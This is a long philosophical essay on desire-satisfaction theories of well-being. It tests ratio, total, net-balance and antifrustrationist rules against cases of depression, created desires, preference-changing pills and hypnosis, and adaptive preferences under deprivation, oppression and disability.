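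Another possibility is to keep counting the eleven desires Anna has lost. Tully objects that desires we have given up don't seem to matter. If he once wanted to be an astronaut but no longer cares at all, not being one doesn't harm him. He adds that if abandoned desires could still harm us, there would be no point in the old advice to give up desires that are hard to satisfy. This is a serious problem for anyone who likes the ratio because of the Epicurean intuition that losing a frustrated desire is good for a person. They can't say that Anna's lost desires still count against her without saying the same of the desires a contented person has wisely given up.

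Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, argues instead that many depressed people haven't lost their desires. He discusses a man who knew that his depression might keep him from his son's wedding. The man had always hated the idea of electroshock therapy, but he had it in the hope of being able to go. When the day came, he couldn't get out of bed, and it broke his heart. Mariqueo-Russell thinks it would be perverse to say that this man didn't really want to go. On his view, a desire can stay strong while losing its power to move the person, and depression does much of its harm by leaving people unable to get things they still want. If Anna still has all twelve desires but now satisfies only two, her ratio is about 0.17 instead of 1.

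This is convincing for the father, whose distress shows how much he wanted to go. It is less convincing for someone who feels no wish to do anything. Tully imagines that depression hides his desire for lasagna, his favourite food, without removing it. He is unaware of the desire, it doesn't affect what he does, and he gets no pleasure from eating lasagna. He doubts that being served lasagna would do him any good. Mariqueo-Russell replies that Tully may want to enjoy the lasagna, in which case a meal he can't enjoy leaves the desire frustrated. But Mariqueo-Russell also accepts that depression sometimes removes desires, and he regards this as a harmless effect of the illness. A defender of the ratio has to go further and treat removing a frustrated desire as an improvement.

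Spaid's case of Jane fits Mariqueo-Russell's account less easily. Jane knows that she is depressed and that treatment would give her back a normal range of desires and pleasures, but she refuses it because she thinks nothing is worth doing. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that she may want to be badly off, since she actively refuses treatment instead of being indifferent to it. He concedes that such a general desire is somewhat contrived, and that specific self-destructive desires are much more common. Jane's own explanation is simpler, and if it is right, she may have no frustrated desire that would lower her ratio.

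Tully's main example raises a problem for the other rules too. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl described prisoners in Nazi concentration camps who stopped getting up for roll call, going to meals, or reacting to threats and punishment. Tully takes these prisoners to have had no desires at all. If so, their ratio is undefined, and the other three rules put them at zero. He argues that every desire theory then implies that beating them would not harm them and freeing them would not benefit them, which he finds absurd. He thinks it doesn't help to consider what they would want if fully informed and rational, because information and reasoning can't produce desires in someone who has none.

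Frankl describes how the prisoners behaved, which doesn't prove that they had no desires left. Yu (2025), in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, argues that the problem arises only when a depressed person has no feelings at all, and that this weakens the objection. One reason to agree is that someone in anguish normally wants it to stop. If Anna were in anguish and wanted relief nine times as much as she wanted to stay in bed, her ratio would be 1/10. If Yu is right, the ratio would still be too high for people who feel nothing, but we could infer little from Anna's perfect score about most people with depression.

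Mariqueo-Russell suggests that when people really have no desires, depression harms them as death does, by depriving them of good things they would otherwise have had. He accepts that this explains why they are worse off than they could be, but not why they are badly off. Someone who measures well-being by the ratio also can't use this explanation, at least in Anna's case. She already has the highest possible score, so her depression can't be depriving her of a better one.

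The figures above support Barrett's defence of totalism against Van der Deijl and Brouwer in cases where people lose desires. On totalism, Anna's well-being falls from 6 to 1 when she becomes depressed, and nobody becomes better off just by ceasing to want things they lack. Totalism is less successful in other respects. It still gives Anna a positive level of well-being, though severe depression seems to be a way of being badly off, and it implies that the woman with twelve desires triples her well-being by forming twelve more that are already satisfied.

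### The prisoner and the pill

Hemmerich argues against antifrustrationism with another case. Beth is in prison and strongly wants to be free. She could try to escape through a secret tunnel and would probably succeed. Another prisoner offers her a pill that is certain to remove this desire immediately and permanently. Apart from this one desire, she would have about as much frustration outside prison as inside. Antifrustrationism implies that the pill is the better choice, because it is certain to remove the frustration, while the escape might fail. Hemmerich finds this absurd and claims that none of the other three rules has this implication.

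He gives no numbers, but adding some shows that his claim is too generous to the ratio. Suppose Beth has ten equally strong desires, eight of them satisfied, and freedom is one of the other two. The pill would leave her with eight satisfied desires out of nine, a ratio of about 0.889. A successful escape would give her nine out of ten, or 0.9. If a failed attempt leaves her at 0.8 and her chance of success is p, the average ratio from trying is 0.8 + 0.1p. This is higher than the pill's ratio only if p is above 8/9, or about 89 per cent. With an 85 per cent chance, which most people would call a likely success, Beth should still take the pill if the ratio is what matters.

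Hemmerich is right about totalism, on which the pill does nothing for Beth and any chance of escape is better. He is also right about the net balance, as long as "likely" means more likely than not. Removing the desire would raise her net balance from 6 to 7, and satisfying it would raise it to 8, so she should try to escape if her chance is better than even. For an escape attempt to give her a higher expected ratio than the pill, her chance of success must exceed the share of her other desires that are satisfied. If she had 99 of the 100 other things she wanted, she should attempt the escape only if her chance was above 99 per cent.

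The chance of success she needs doesn't depend on how much she wants to be free. Suppose her desire for freedom is ten times as strong as each of the others. Her ratio is now 8/19, the pill would still raise it to 8/9, and escaping would raise it to 18/19. She still needs an 8/9 chance of success, because strengthening the desire increases her gain from satisfying it and her gain from losing it in the same proportion.

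A defender of the ratio could say that Beth should judge both options by the desires she has now. The pill would then leave her at 8/10, since her desire for freedom would still count, and any chance of reaching 9/10 would be better. This gives the right advice, but once she takes the pill, her ratio is 8/9 and she counts as better off than before. The defender must say either that she would be right to refuse something that would improve her life, or that a desire she no longer has can still count against her, which Tully denied in the astronaut case.

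Alternatively, Beth might want to go on caring about her freedom. If this is one of her eight satisfied desires, taking the pill would frustrate it and leave her with seven satisfied desires out of nine, or about 0.78, which is slightly worse than doing nothing. But a pill that also removed her desire to go on caring would leave her with seven out of eight, or 0.875, and she would again be better off taking it unless her chance of escaping was above 75 per cent.

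## Whether creating satisfied preferences benefits anyone

Totalism handles lost desires better than the ratio does, but not new ones. If a person gains a desire that is already satisfied, her total and her net balance both rise by the desire's full strength, whatever the desire is for. The ratio cannot rise above 1, but the total and the net balance have no upper limit. By either of those two measures, a person who had everything she wanted could keep improving her life indefinitely by wanting more things that are already the case.

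### Three created desires

Parfit used an imaginary drug to argue against what he called summative theories, which add up the satisfaction of all a person's desires over a life and subtract the frustration. In his example, he offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, but the desire becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. He guarantees ample supplies, so you always satisfy it in time, and the rest of each day goes on as before. You would rather not be an addict, but this preference is weaker than the craving you satisfy every morning.

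Suppose a woman's desires on an ordinary day have a total strength of 50, of which 40 is satisfied. The drug gives her a satisfied desire of strength 9 and a frustrated desire to be cured, of strength 2. Her satisfied total rises from 40 to 49, her net balance from 30 to 37, and her ratio from 0.8 to about 0.803. Antifrustrationism is the only one of the four rules on which the drug makes her worse off, with a score of −12 instead of −10. Parfit found it implausible that the injections benefit her at all.

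Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that the case is possible as Parfit describes it. Someone who badly wants the injection, knows it is happening and still wants it while it happens would surely get some pleasure from it. Parfit's own account of pleasure implies the same. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, Parfit is acting much like a friend who introduces you to morning coffee, which you then crave and get every day. Heathwood compares the wish to be cured to a preference against innocent pleasures left over from a severe religious upbringing. It would be best to lose that preference, but a person who can't is still better off enjoying the pleasures.

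This is a good reply to Parfit, but it depends on the pleasure, and satisfying some created desires brings none. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, imagines that we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. If Kate lives far away and never hears about the paint, she gets no pleasure from it, and it is hard to see how else she benefits. A theorist who counts only desires about the person's own life can dismiss this case. Heathwood thinks that restriction excludes too much, since a team's victory seems good for its devoted fans even though it isn't a fact about their own lives.

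Hemmerich describes a case that the restriction doesn't rule out. When Gertrude turns 80, she forms a desire to live past 70. She wants this for its own sake, as do some people who think a good life has to reach a certain length. She then forms desires to live past 65, past 60 and past 55. These desires are trivially satisfied, but they are about her own life, and full information would not remove them. Many people want to live past 70, so the desire isn't strange. On totalism and the net balance, each new desire makes Gertrude better off as soon as she forms it. Hemmerich stipulates that she doesn't feel glad or grateful about her age, because those feelings might be good for her in themselves.

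Hemmerich uses an example from his own life to answer the objection that nobody really wants what they know they already have. At school a friend told him about Euler's identity, an equation that links several basic mathematical constants, and he found it so beautiful that he wanted it to be true. He later learned that it had been proved, and he still wants it to be true, in the sense that he would be disappointed to find out it wasn't. His pleasure at the proof lasted only a moment, though the desire and the belief have lasted ever since. This counts against some theories on which pleasure just consists in wanting something and believing that it is so, which would imply that Gertrude must be pleased.

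A theorist could also refuse to count trivially satisfied desires, such as those already satisfied when they are formed. Suppose Dorothy forms a strong desire to live past 50 one second before her fiftieth birthday. That desire would count, but the same desire formed a second later would not, and such a small difference in timing can't matter that much. The theorist could avoid this problem by excluding desires that are almost certain to come true without anyone trying to satisfy them. But suppose Eve badly wants to see her friend Florence. This restriction would imply that seeing Florence is good for Eve if they have arranged to have coffee, but not if they are unknowingly sitting in the same train carriage and will meet when they get off. Excluding every desire that is almost certain to be satisfied would treat the two meetings alike, but then neither would benefit Eve, and nor would a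 favourite lunch that she was sure to get.

Desire theorists often accept odd results about odd people. If a man's one passion is counting blades of grass, they say, then perhaps counting grass is good for him. Hemmerich points out that this reply is harder to make here. The grass-counter already cares about grass, but these rules imply that someone who doesn't care about arithmetic would be better off if they started wanting 396 plus 575 to equal 971.

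### The proactive and reactive views

These cases divide people who otherwise accept the same theory. In 1989 the political philosopher Brian Barry compared the disagreement to one about population, in which some people think it good to make people happy but are neutral about creating happy people. Barry suggested that one could likewise want to satisfy the desires people have but be neutral about giving them new desires that are satisfied. *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz 2023) develops this idea into two versions of the desire theory. On the proactive view, acquiring a new satisfied desire directly benefits a person. On the reactive view, a person can directly benefit only from the satisfaction of desires they already have.

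The proactive view fits a good deal of ordinary kindness. People think they do a friend a favour by introducing her to a hobby or a dish that she comes to love, and they think something is missing from the life of a person who cares about very little. But the hobby is weaker evidence than it looks, because the friend probably enjoys it and probably already wanted interesting things to do. Someone with the reactive view can explain the benefit by that earlier desire.

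The value of continued life is harder to explain on the reactive view. A heartbroken lover may want nothing from the years ahead, and a newborn, who wants little beyond milk and warmth, has no desires about them at all. Yet if either dies, we think they lose a great deal, including years full of things they would have come to want and get. That loss is easy to explain on the proactive view, but on the reactive view further life benefits them only so far as it satisfies desires they have now.

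Another argument is that if giving someone a frustrated desire harms her, then, by symmetry, giving her a satisfied one should benefit her. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, supports the claim about harm by comparing two people on a cloudy day, one who wants sun and one who doesn't care about the weather. If we assume that satisfied desires are good, the person who doesn't care is at a neutral level, and the one who wants sun seems worse off, so her life must contain something positively bad. However, Heathwood tentatively concludes that the bad counterpart of a satisfied desire is a realised aversion, not a frustrated desire. The person who wants sun might then be worse off because she dislikes the cloud. If so, gaining a frustrated desire isn't bad in itself, and the symmetry argument's premise fails.

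One reason for the reactive view is that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit our desires. Someone who changed the facts to make his beliefs true would misunderstand what believing is for, and Dietz suggests that changing our desires to match the facts may strike us as a similar kind of cheating. The philosopher Connie Rosati holds that what is good for a person must suit her, and that using hypnosis or brain surgery to make her care about something changes her to suit it instead. This is close to the worry about alienation that leads many people to the desire theory.

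The reactive view also fits better with the idea that nothing is good for people regardless of what they care about. On the proactive view, a person should have more satisfied desires even if she doesn't want more of them. Dietz points out that this makes the view resemble hedonism, which treats pleasure in the same way. Someone who became a desire theorist to avoid lists of things that are good for everyone may object that the proactive view still has such a list, with satisfied desires as its only item.

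### The hypnotised book buyer

Dietz uses an example to show why the reactive view is hard to state. Someone hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French epic. Even if the hypnosis did not benefit her, getting the book would surely make her better off now that she wants it. She has a reason to buy it, and anyone who cares about her has a reason to give it to her.

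Now suppose the hypnosis hasn't happened yet. A bystander who knows it will happen but can't prevent it orders the book today so that it will arrive when she wants it. He seems to benefit her too. He is responding to a desire she will have whatever he does, and it would be strange if his help counted for nothing just because he had to order early.

Satisfying a created desire therefore seems to count once the desire exists, and even before that for people who can't affect whether it will exist. A theory that keeps the reactive view then has to explain why it isn't a benefit to create the desire and satisfy it, without denying that the book is good for her. That requirement rules out the simplest repair, which is to ignore any desire with the wrong kind of cause, such as hypnosis.

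### Desires about a whole life

Parfit responded by changing which desires count. He first considered ignoring desires that a person would prefer not to have, which would exclude the craving for the drug. But someone in agony intensely wants it to end and would prefer not to have that desire either, so the rule would imply that agony isn't bad for him. Parfit therefore proposed counting only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and if you became one, you would prefer to stop. Only these preferences count on a global theory, because you have already taken the morning cravings into account in forming them.

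Heathwood finds the idea of a global preference obscure. You can consider this morning's injection as a part of your life as a whole, so it isn't clear why the desire for it doesn't count as global. Even a major desire, such as the hope of becoming a philosopher, isn't about one's whole life. Hemmerich's objection seems to me more damaging because it applies however Parfit distinguishes global preferences from local ones. Gertrude's desire to live past 70 is about her whole life, so the global theory still implies that she gains from forming it.

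Parfit had a further argument for the global theory. He compared fifty years of extremely high quality with an endless life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If we add up satisfied desires, the second life is better once it is long enough, and Parfit could not believe this. Heathwood answers with a series of lives, each twice as long as the one before and about 95 per cent as good in each year. After ninety steps, a year would be only about 1 per cent as good as a year of the original life. But every life in the series seems better than the one before, so the last must be better than the first.

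Each step is hard to reject, but by the ninetieth the life would last more than 10²⁸ years, and it is doubtful that anyone has reliable intuitions about a life that long. Even if Heathwood is right, his argument supports adding up the goods in a longer life. It doesn't show that merely forming a desire for something one already has is one of those goods.

### Antifrustrationism

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes Fehige's summary of antifrustrationism: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." This view answers the puzzle about the book. In Singer's image of the moral ledger, hypnotising the woman enters a debit and buying the book cancels it. She is better off with the book than without it, but no better off than if nobody had hypnotised her. The bystander also benefits her, since he prevents a debit from remaining on the ledger.

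The view handles Kate and Gertrude equally well, but it implies that a life in which every desire is satisfied is no better for the person than never having existed, and that a single frustrated desire makes it worse. Fehige accepts this bleak conclusion. Adding Singer's number L avoids it, but nothing else in the theory explains the number, and Singer concedes that it seems ad hoc.

The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that views like antifrustrationism can count a premature death as bad when it frustrates a person's preferences or ruins the projects of a lifetime. This reasoning applies to a novelist who dies halfway through her book, but not to the newborn or the heartbroken lover, whose deaths would frustrate few desires and prevent many later frustrations.

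Hemmerich argues that no new rule is likely to do better. Anna's depression has left her with one satisfied desire, to lie in bed all day. If creating satisfied desires never benefits anyone, nothing could make her better off, because she has no frustrated desire to satisfy and new frustrated desires would hardly help. So a rule that gives the right answer about Gertrude seems bound to give the wrong one about Anna. This is a strong argument against any theory on which well-being depends only on how many desires a person has, how strong they are and how fully they are satisfied. A theory on which it also matters what the desires are for could treat Anna's recovered interest in her friends differently from Gertrude's interest in having passed 65.

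Dietz adds that antifrustrationism doesn't really give supporters of the reactive view what they wanted, which was for well-being to depend on what a person happens to care about. It treats frustration as bad for everyone, whether or not they mind it, much as a one-sided hedonist might treat pain. The worry about alienation also gives no reason to think that the best possible life is merely not bad.

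### Actual and present desires

Barry's remark that what matters is satisfying "the wants that I actually have" suggests another repair, which is to judge every possible course of a person's life by the desires she has in the actual one. Suppose the hypnotist makes the woman want the book and then buys it for her. Judged by her actual desires, she would have gained just as much if he had bought the book without hypnotising her, so the hypnosis gave her nothing. The reactive view requires this conclusion, but the repair reaches it by claiming that she would have benefited from a book she didn't want. The philosopher Eden Lin notes a more extreme result, that a person could count as well off in an imagined life that frustrated every desire she had in it, as long as it contained what she actually wants.

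Parfit objects that the preferences used to judge a choice can depend on the choice itself. In his example, he stays at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and is glad he did. If he had gone to the party, he would have been glad of that instead. Judged by the preferences he has after choosing, each evening would have been better than the other, which is impossible. He proposes comparing how strongly he would favour each evening if he had it. If he would be mildly glad of the party and very glad of the play, he should read the play.

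Heathwood accepts this solution and its uncomfortable implication. In one case, a billionaire offers you a new life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends and a career that don't interest you, and you can never see your present friends or family again. A drug will make you want all of it and stop missing your old life, and you will end up with far more of what you want. Heathwood believes he would be better off accepting, but he would refuse, and he doesn't think that would be irrational. Many people will agree with his refusal more readily than with his view that accepting would benefit him. Judging the offer by present desires explains the refusal, but it also implies that a man who has never wanted to try an unfamiliar cuisine would gain nothing by trying it, even if he would love it.

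Other theorists count only the desires a person has at the time of the judgement. On this view, the claim that getting the book will make the woman's life go better becomes true only after the hypnosis, even though the whole course of her life has not changed. The bystander who orders the book early no longer benefits her. The view also implies that saving for retirement does not benefit a young man who doesn't yet care about being old.

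Appealing to idealised preferences doesn't help much. Before the hypnosis, the woman wouldn't want the book even if she were fully informed, for the same reason that she doesn't want it now. After the hypnosis, full information about medieval poetry would give her no obvious reason to stop wanting it.

### Well-being relative to a choice

Dietz constructs another theory, choice-relative desire satisfactionism. It holds that a satisfied desire benefits someone, from the perspective of a given evaluator at a given time, only if the existence of the desire doesn't depend on what that evaluator does then. The hypnotist can't count the woman's future desire for the book as a reason to hypnotise her, since the desire depends on his choice. The bystander can count it, because she will have the desire whatever the bystander does. Once the hypnosis is over, the hypnotist can count it too.

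This gives the right answer to each of them when they act. But it means that a person's level of well-being is always relative to a particular person at a particular time. If you can influence your sister's desires and a stranger can't, the two of you could know every fact about her life and correctly reach different conclusions about how well it is going.

The theory also fails to make the hypnosis neutral. The desire counts from the bystander's perspective, so he should regard hypnotising the woman and giving her the book as a benefit to her. If she has no control over the hypnosis, the desire also counts from her own perspective, so she should welcome it, while the hypnotist should see no benefit in it. That is an odd result for a view whose supporters wanted to protect people from having others shape their desires. Dietz presents these as serious problems and doesn't endorse the theory.

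### Reasons to change what people want

The reactive view may be right about what people should do but wrong about what makes them better off. The philosopher Dale Dorsey proposes that people's prudential reasons, those concerning their own well-being, are reasons to promote what they want independently of the action in question. In a case Dorsey adapts from Richard Arneson, an athlete can pursue his dream of Olympic achievement, with mixed success, or take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he will easily manage. Dorsey grants that the pill would make the athlete better off but denies that this gives him a prudential reason to take it.

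Dietz agrees that the athlete should refuse the pill but disagrees with the explanation. Dorsey calls settling for shuffleboard a terrible tragedy, and anyone who believes that presumably believes the athlete would be worse off. If the pill really would make him better off, it is hard to see how a reason concerned only with his well-being could count against taking it. Dietz suggests that the athlete may have other kinds of reasons to refuse, such as being true to himself, and that respect for autonomy may give other people a reason not to change his desires for him. These reasons can explain the refusal, but a large enough gain in well-being could outweigh them.

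Not everyone finds it tragic to replace one's attachments. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* raises the worry that we can't really cherish people if we would abandon them for whatever brought us more well-being. It also considers the reply that someone willing to do this is making a decision about his own life and attitudes.

Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, goes further and argues that changing preferences to fit the world is sometimes morally right. Preference utilitarianism is the theory that the right action maximises overall preference satisfaction, and Zinke defends a liberal version on which it doesn't matter whether one changes the facts or the preferences. In Zinke's example, a teenager called Ann longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons will improve, so her parents should try to interest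 her in painting or sport. Later she wants to honeymoon in the mountains, while her husband Ben wants the sea. They can afford only one trip and are determined to go together, so they can both be satisfied only if one of them comes to want something else.

An obvious objection is that people don't want others to tamper with their preferences. Zinke replies that one could change that preference first. This answers the objection on utilitarian terms, but it also shows that a person's existing wishes have little protection if satisfaction is all that matters. Zinke then imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates the strongest possible preference for everything that is true. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the machine makes everyone passionately want it to be even.

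If well-being is the ratio of satisfied desires to all desires, the machine can maximize the well-being of anyone who still has a satisfied desire just by deleting their unsatisfied ones. Under totalism, only the new satisfied preferences benefit them. Someone who switches from the ratio to a total because the ratio counts erasing desires as a benefit must therefore accept that creating satisfied preferences is a benefit.

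Zinke finds it counterintuitive that we should plug everyone in, and considers preventing this with the principle that we should satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. But preference utilitarianism gives no reason for this priority. The natural reasons concern autonomy or being the author of one's own preferences, rather than the amount of satisfaction.

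Ann's existing preferences may explain why changing some of them seems right. She and Ben want to travel together more than either wants a particular view, so if Ben comes to like the mountains, he gets something he already wanted. As a teenager, Ann presumably wanted to be good at something and to be admired for it, and painting might give her that. Neither case then requires us to think that a new satisfied preference is good for someone in itself. But a utilitarian who explains the cases this way gives existing preferences a special status, and still has to say why the book is good for the woman who was hypnotised into wanting it.

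## Preferences shaped by deprivation or by other people

Poverty, custom and advertising change what people want all the time, often without their noticing. A desire theorist can dismiss the hypothetical preference adjustment machine as too far-fetched, but not the case of a girl who stops wanting an education because she can't have one.

### How a want adapts

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or drops in response to what they can get. The standard example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. *Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016), a chapter first published in 1983, uses the fox to question utilitarian theories that judge social choices by how well they satisfy people's wants. On such a theory, keeping the fox from the grapes is no loss to him, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he believes he can't have them,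 so his preferences can hardly justify keeping the grapes from him.

Suppose a girl wants to be an engineer, but her family takes her out of school at twelve. At first her desire is as strong as ever, and every reminder of it hurts. Over the years it weakens, until engineering seems dull to her. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster holds that this change happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the painful dissonance of wanting what one can't have. The girl would therefore sincerely deny that leaving school had changed her mind. Her satisfaction ratio has gone up, as it does whenever someone loses a frustrated desire, although she has nothing she didn't have before.

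She may also come to care more about the housework she is allowed to do. Under totalism, her lost interest in engineering makes no difference, but this new enthusiasm counts as a gain, so replacing the ratio with a total solves only half of the problem.

The fable of the fox and the grapes can be read in two ways. The philosopher Donald Bruckner notes that people usually tell it as a story about a false belief, in which the fox still likes sweet grapes but wrongly thinks these are sour. On the other reading, his taste has changed, and he now finds even sweet grapes too sour. Correcting his beliefs would make him want the grapes again only on the first reading, so theories that count informed desires can answer only that version.

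The fox may also be a weaker example than he seems. In La Fontaine's version, which Elster prints at the head of the chapter, he is nearly dying of hunger. If he wanted the grapes only as food, a theory that counts just what people want for its own sake would ignore the grapes and count his desire not to be hungry. His ratio then wouldn't rise when he stopped wanting the grapes. In much real deprivation, people may likewise stop hoping for a particular remedy while still wanting not to be hungry, ill or in pain.

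The preface to the 2016 edition attributes two complaints to Elster, in *Sour Grapes*. The first is that if preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy people, so the instruction to satisfy them would give no guidance. That is true, but real people adapt slowly and incompletely. The second, which is harder to answer, is that satisfying an adapted preference isn't good enough, because the fox would have been better off with the grapes. Heathwood lists this among the objections still facing the desire theory. Someone who adapts gets everything he wants, yet his situation still seems unfortunate, and Heathwood allows that the theory may be unable to explain why.

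### Sen's and Nussbaum's cases

The economist Amartya Sen raised the same problem about poverty. He argued that landless labourers, beggars and dominated wives often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies, because constant longing would make their lives unbearable. Anyone who measured their well-being by fulfilled desires would then underestimate how deprived they were. Sen cited a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Women in the region generally had worse health and nutrition than men, yet only 2.5 per cent of the widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with nearly half of the widowers. The survey is indirect evidence, since it recorded what people said about their health and not what they wanted. The widows may have wanted to be well as much as the widowers did but thought their illnesses not worth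 mentioning.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives examples from India. Vasanti stayed for years with a violent husband and regarded abuse as part of a woman's lot. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln for less than the men earned and, unlike them, had no chance of moving up to better-paid work, but she didn't complain. In a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, malnourished women without a reliable supply of clean water seemed to feel no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it, after which they began to make demands. Nussbaum concludes that political principles can't rest on the preferences people happen to have. A theory that gives all existing preferences equal standing, she writes, "makes it impossible to conduct a radical critique of unjust institutions".

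Only some of these women seem to have lost a desire, though. Vasanti found the abuse painful and bad, so she presumably always wanted it to stop, but she didn't believe she could expect anything better. This kind of resignation leaves the frustrated desire in place, and an accurate count would include it. The women without clean water are more like Elster's fox, but even they may have preferred clean water all along without thinking they could have it.

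### Adapting, revising and learning

People also give up ambitions in ways that seem healthy. Suppose Clara, Ines and Ruth all once wanted to be concert pianists but no longer do. A conservatoire rejected Clara, and within a year she had come to think of concert life as shallow, without realising that the rejection had influenced her. Ines was also rejected. She admitted to herself that it hurt, thought about what else she could do with music, and gradually trained herself to care more about teaching. Ruth got in, toured for two years, and found that she hated performing. If their desires are otherwise the same, their satisfaction ratios have risen by the same amount, but most people would be uneasy only about Clara.

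Ruth's case is the simplest, because she has learned something about concert life. She would turn down another tour, whereas a late offer from the conservatoire might well revive Clara's ambition. Reopening the option is therefore a useful test of whether someone has learned or adapted. It isn't conclusive, since after thirty years of despising concert life Clara might refuse as firmly as Ruth.

Ines's case is harder to distinguish from Clara's, because both women changed their preferences when the same option was closed to them. Ines did roughly what the Stoics advised. Epictetus, who was born into slavery, told his students to wish for events to happen as they do happen. One explanation of the difference is that Ines chose her new aims, while Clara's came from a process she was unaware of. But people don't know where many of their preferences came from, and this often seems harmless. The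 philosopher Ann Levey traces her love of meatloaf to her mother's excellent meatloaf, and her dislike of high heels to the brothers who ridiculed her when she tried them. Her taste for meatloaf would be no worse if she had never noticed where it came from.

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues instead that deliberate revision, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with coherent preferences. Clara might still envy her friends who perform and rank musicians by how well they play in public, so her contempt for concert life conflicts with her other attitudes. Ines has changed her standards along with her ambition. Elster's chapter also quotes S.-C. Kolm, who allows that the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if he had not reached it through an illusion about the grapes.

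*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* gives a related diagnosis: some people who adapt change what they mean by the reasons they give for their new preference. Clara might always have said she wanted a serious musical life, meaning she wanted to play at the highest level. Now she says the same thing but means playing for herself, away from audiences. The article replies to Dorsey, who argues that if the typical examples of adaptive preferences are a problem, it can't be because they are adaptive.

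These accounts make it plausible that Clara has reasoned badly. They don't show that she is worse off than Ines, since both lack the same career and may enjoy their lives equally. Dorsey's point therefore seems right about well-being. Clara's kind of change is worse mainly because she lost the desire, and with it her motive for applying, without ever considering whether to apply again. Ines could consider that before she gave up. The prayer at the head of Elster's chapter makes clear why this matters, since it asks for serenity to accept what one can't change, courage to change what one can, and wisdom to know the difference. Losing the motive may not matter much for one pianist, but it matters a great deal when a village stops wanting clean water that the government could supply.

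The ratio also fails when people revise their preferences deliberately. A slave who followed Epictetus's advice perfectly would have a ratio of 1, but nobody should conclude that slavery had done him no harm. We can admire how he reached his serenity and still think he lacks something that would have made his life better.

### The defence of adaptive preferences

Writers on development often object that poor women adapt to oppression and come to prefer things that don't help them flourish, so preference satisfaction can't measure how well off they are. One of Baber's two replies to Nussbaum, in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), is that the women in Nussbaum's examples don't prefer their conditions to better ones. Jayamma, one of these women, may prefer carrying bricks at a kiln to having no wage, but that doesn't mean she prefers it to skilled work at a man's pay. If she would choose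 the skilled work, given the chance and knowing about it, then a preference theory implies that she is badly off and gives a reason to change how the kiln treats women.

This reply is convincing about Jayamma and Vasanti, but it defends a ranking of possible lives, not a ratio of satisfied wants. If Jayamma never thinks about skilled work, she may have no frustrated desire for it that would lower the ratio, even though she would rank it above the work she has. The reply also doesn't cover someone who has adapted so fully that she would refuse the better job if the kiln offered it.

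Baber's other reply is that people like that are typically better off if they get what they have come to want, even when deprivation gave them a taste for conditions that others think bad. If they are badly off, Baber argues, it is because they can't get things that they too would consider more desirable. The first claim is hard to deny, since taking away someone's remaining comforts wouldn't make up for the loss of better ones. But the second assumes that some better alternative still appeals to them, which isn't true of people who have adapted completely.

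Bruckner (2009) defends adapted preferences themselves. He counts any preference that a person adjusts to fit the available options as adaptive, and argues that many of these are fully rational and worth acting on. He judges them by whether the person endorses them on reflection. If Clara learned how her contempt for concert life arose and still stood by it, Bruckner would see nothing wrong with it. He also rejects the view that people who aim very low to avoid frustration are wasting their lives.

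Bruckner admits that the idea of reflective endorsement needs more work. People can reflect and still endorse circular preferences, such as preferring apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, but requiring them to know everything relevant would be too demanding. The standards people use when they reflect may also have adapted. A woman who has always heard that education is unsuitable for women may reflect on her indifference to school and approve of it for that reason.

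In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad from another. The argument relies on transformative experiences, which change people so much that different things become good for them. Suppose the girl who left school at twelve loves running a household at forty. An engineering career might now do her less good than the life she has. But at twelve she could still have taken either path, either would have transformed her, and staying at school might have been better for her. Terlazzo holds that both judgements can be true on all the most widely defended theories of well-being, not only the desire theory.

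This seems the most promising defence, because it lets us believe the woman when she says she is content, without having to conclude that her family did nothing wrong. But it requires a way to compare two lives in which she would have wanted very different things.

### Disability

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that it can be a mistake to call a preference adaptive. Many disabled people say they value their lives as they are, and some say they wouldn't want to stop being disabled. Critics may reply that these people have simply adapted, as an abused wife might come to prefer staying with her husband. Barnes objects that this reply assumes what critics need to prove, that disability makes these people's lives worse. We distrust the wife's preference because we already have good reason to think abuse is bad for her. To distrust a deaf woman's wish to remain deaf in the same way, we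 would need independent reason to think deafness makes her life worse, and what deaf people say about their lives is some of the best evidence on that question.

The critic's reasoning would also support implausible conclusions about gay people. A gay man in a homophobic society has fewer options than his straight neighbours and may have come to accept that. Few people would now say that he is glad to be gay only because he has adapted, or that he would be better off straight. Barnes thinks that disability, like being gay, makes people different without by itself making them worse off.

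Barnes's objection rests only on the claim that restricted options and a contented person don't together show that the contentment is mistaken, so it can hold even if she is wrong about disability in general. Someone who thinks a particular disability is harmful can still argue for this on other grounds, such as pain or the reports of people who have lived both with and without it. Wrongly labelling a preference as adaptive can also harm people if it affects how others treat them. Some philosophers hold that we may interfere more freely with someone who acts on an adaptive preference that isn't autonomous, so the label could leave disabled people with less control over their own lives.

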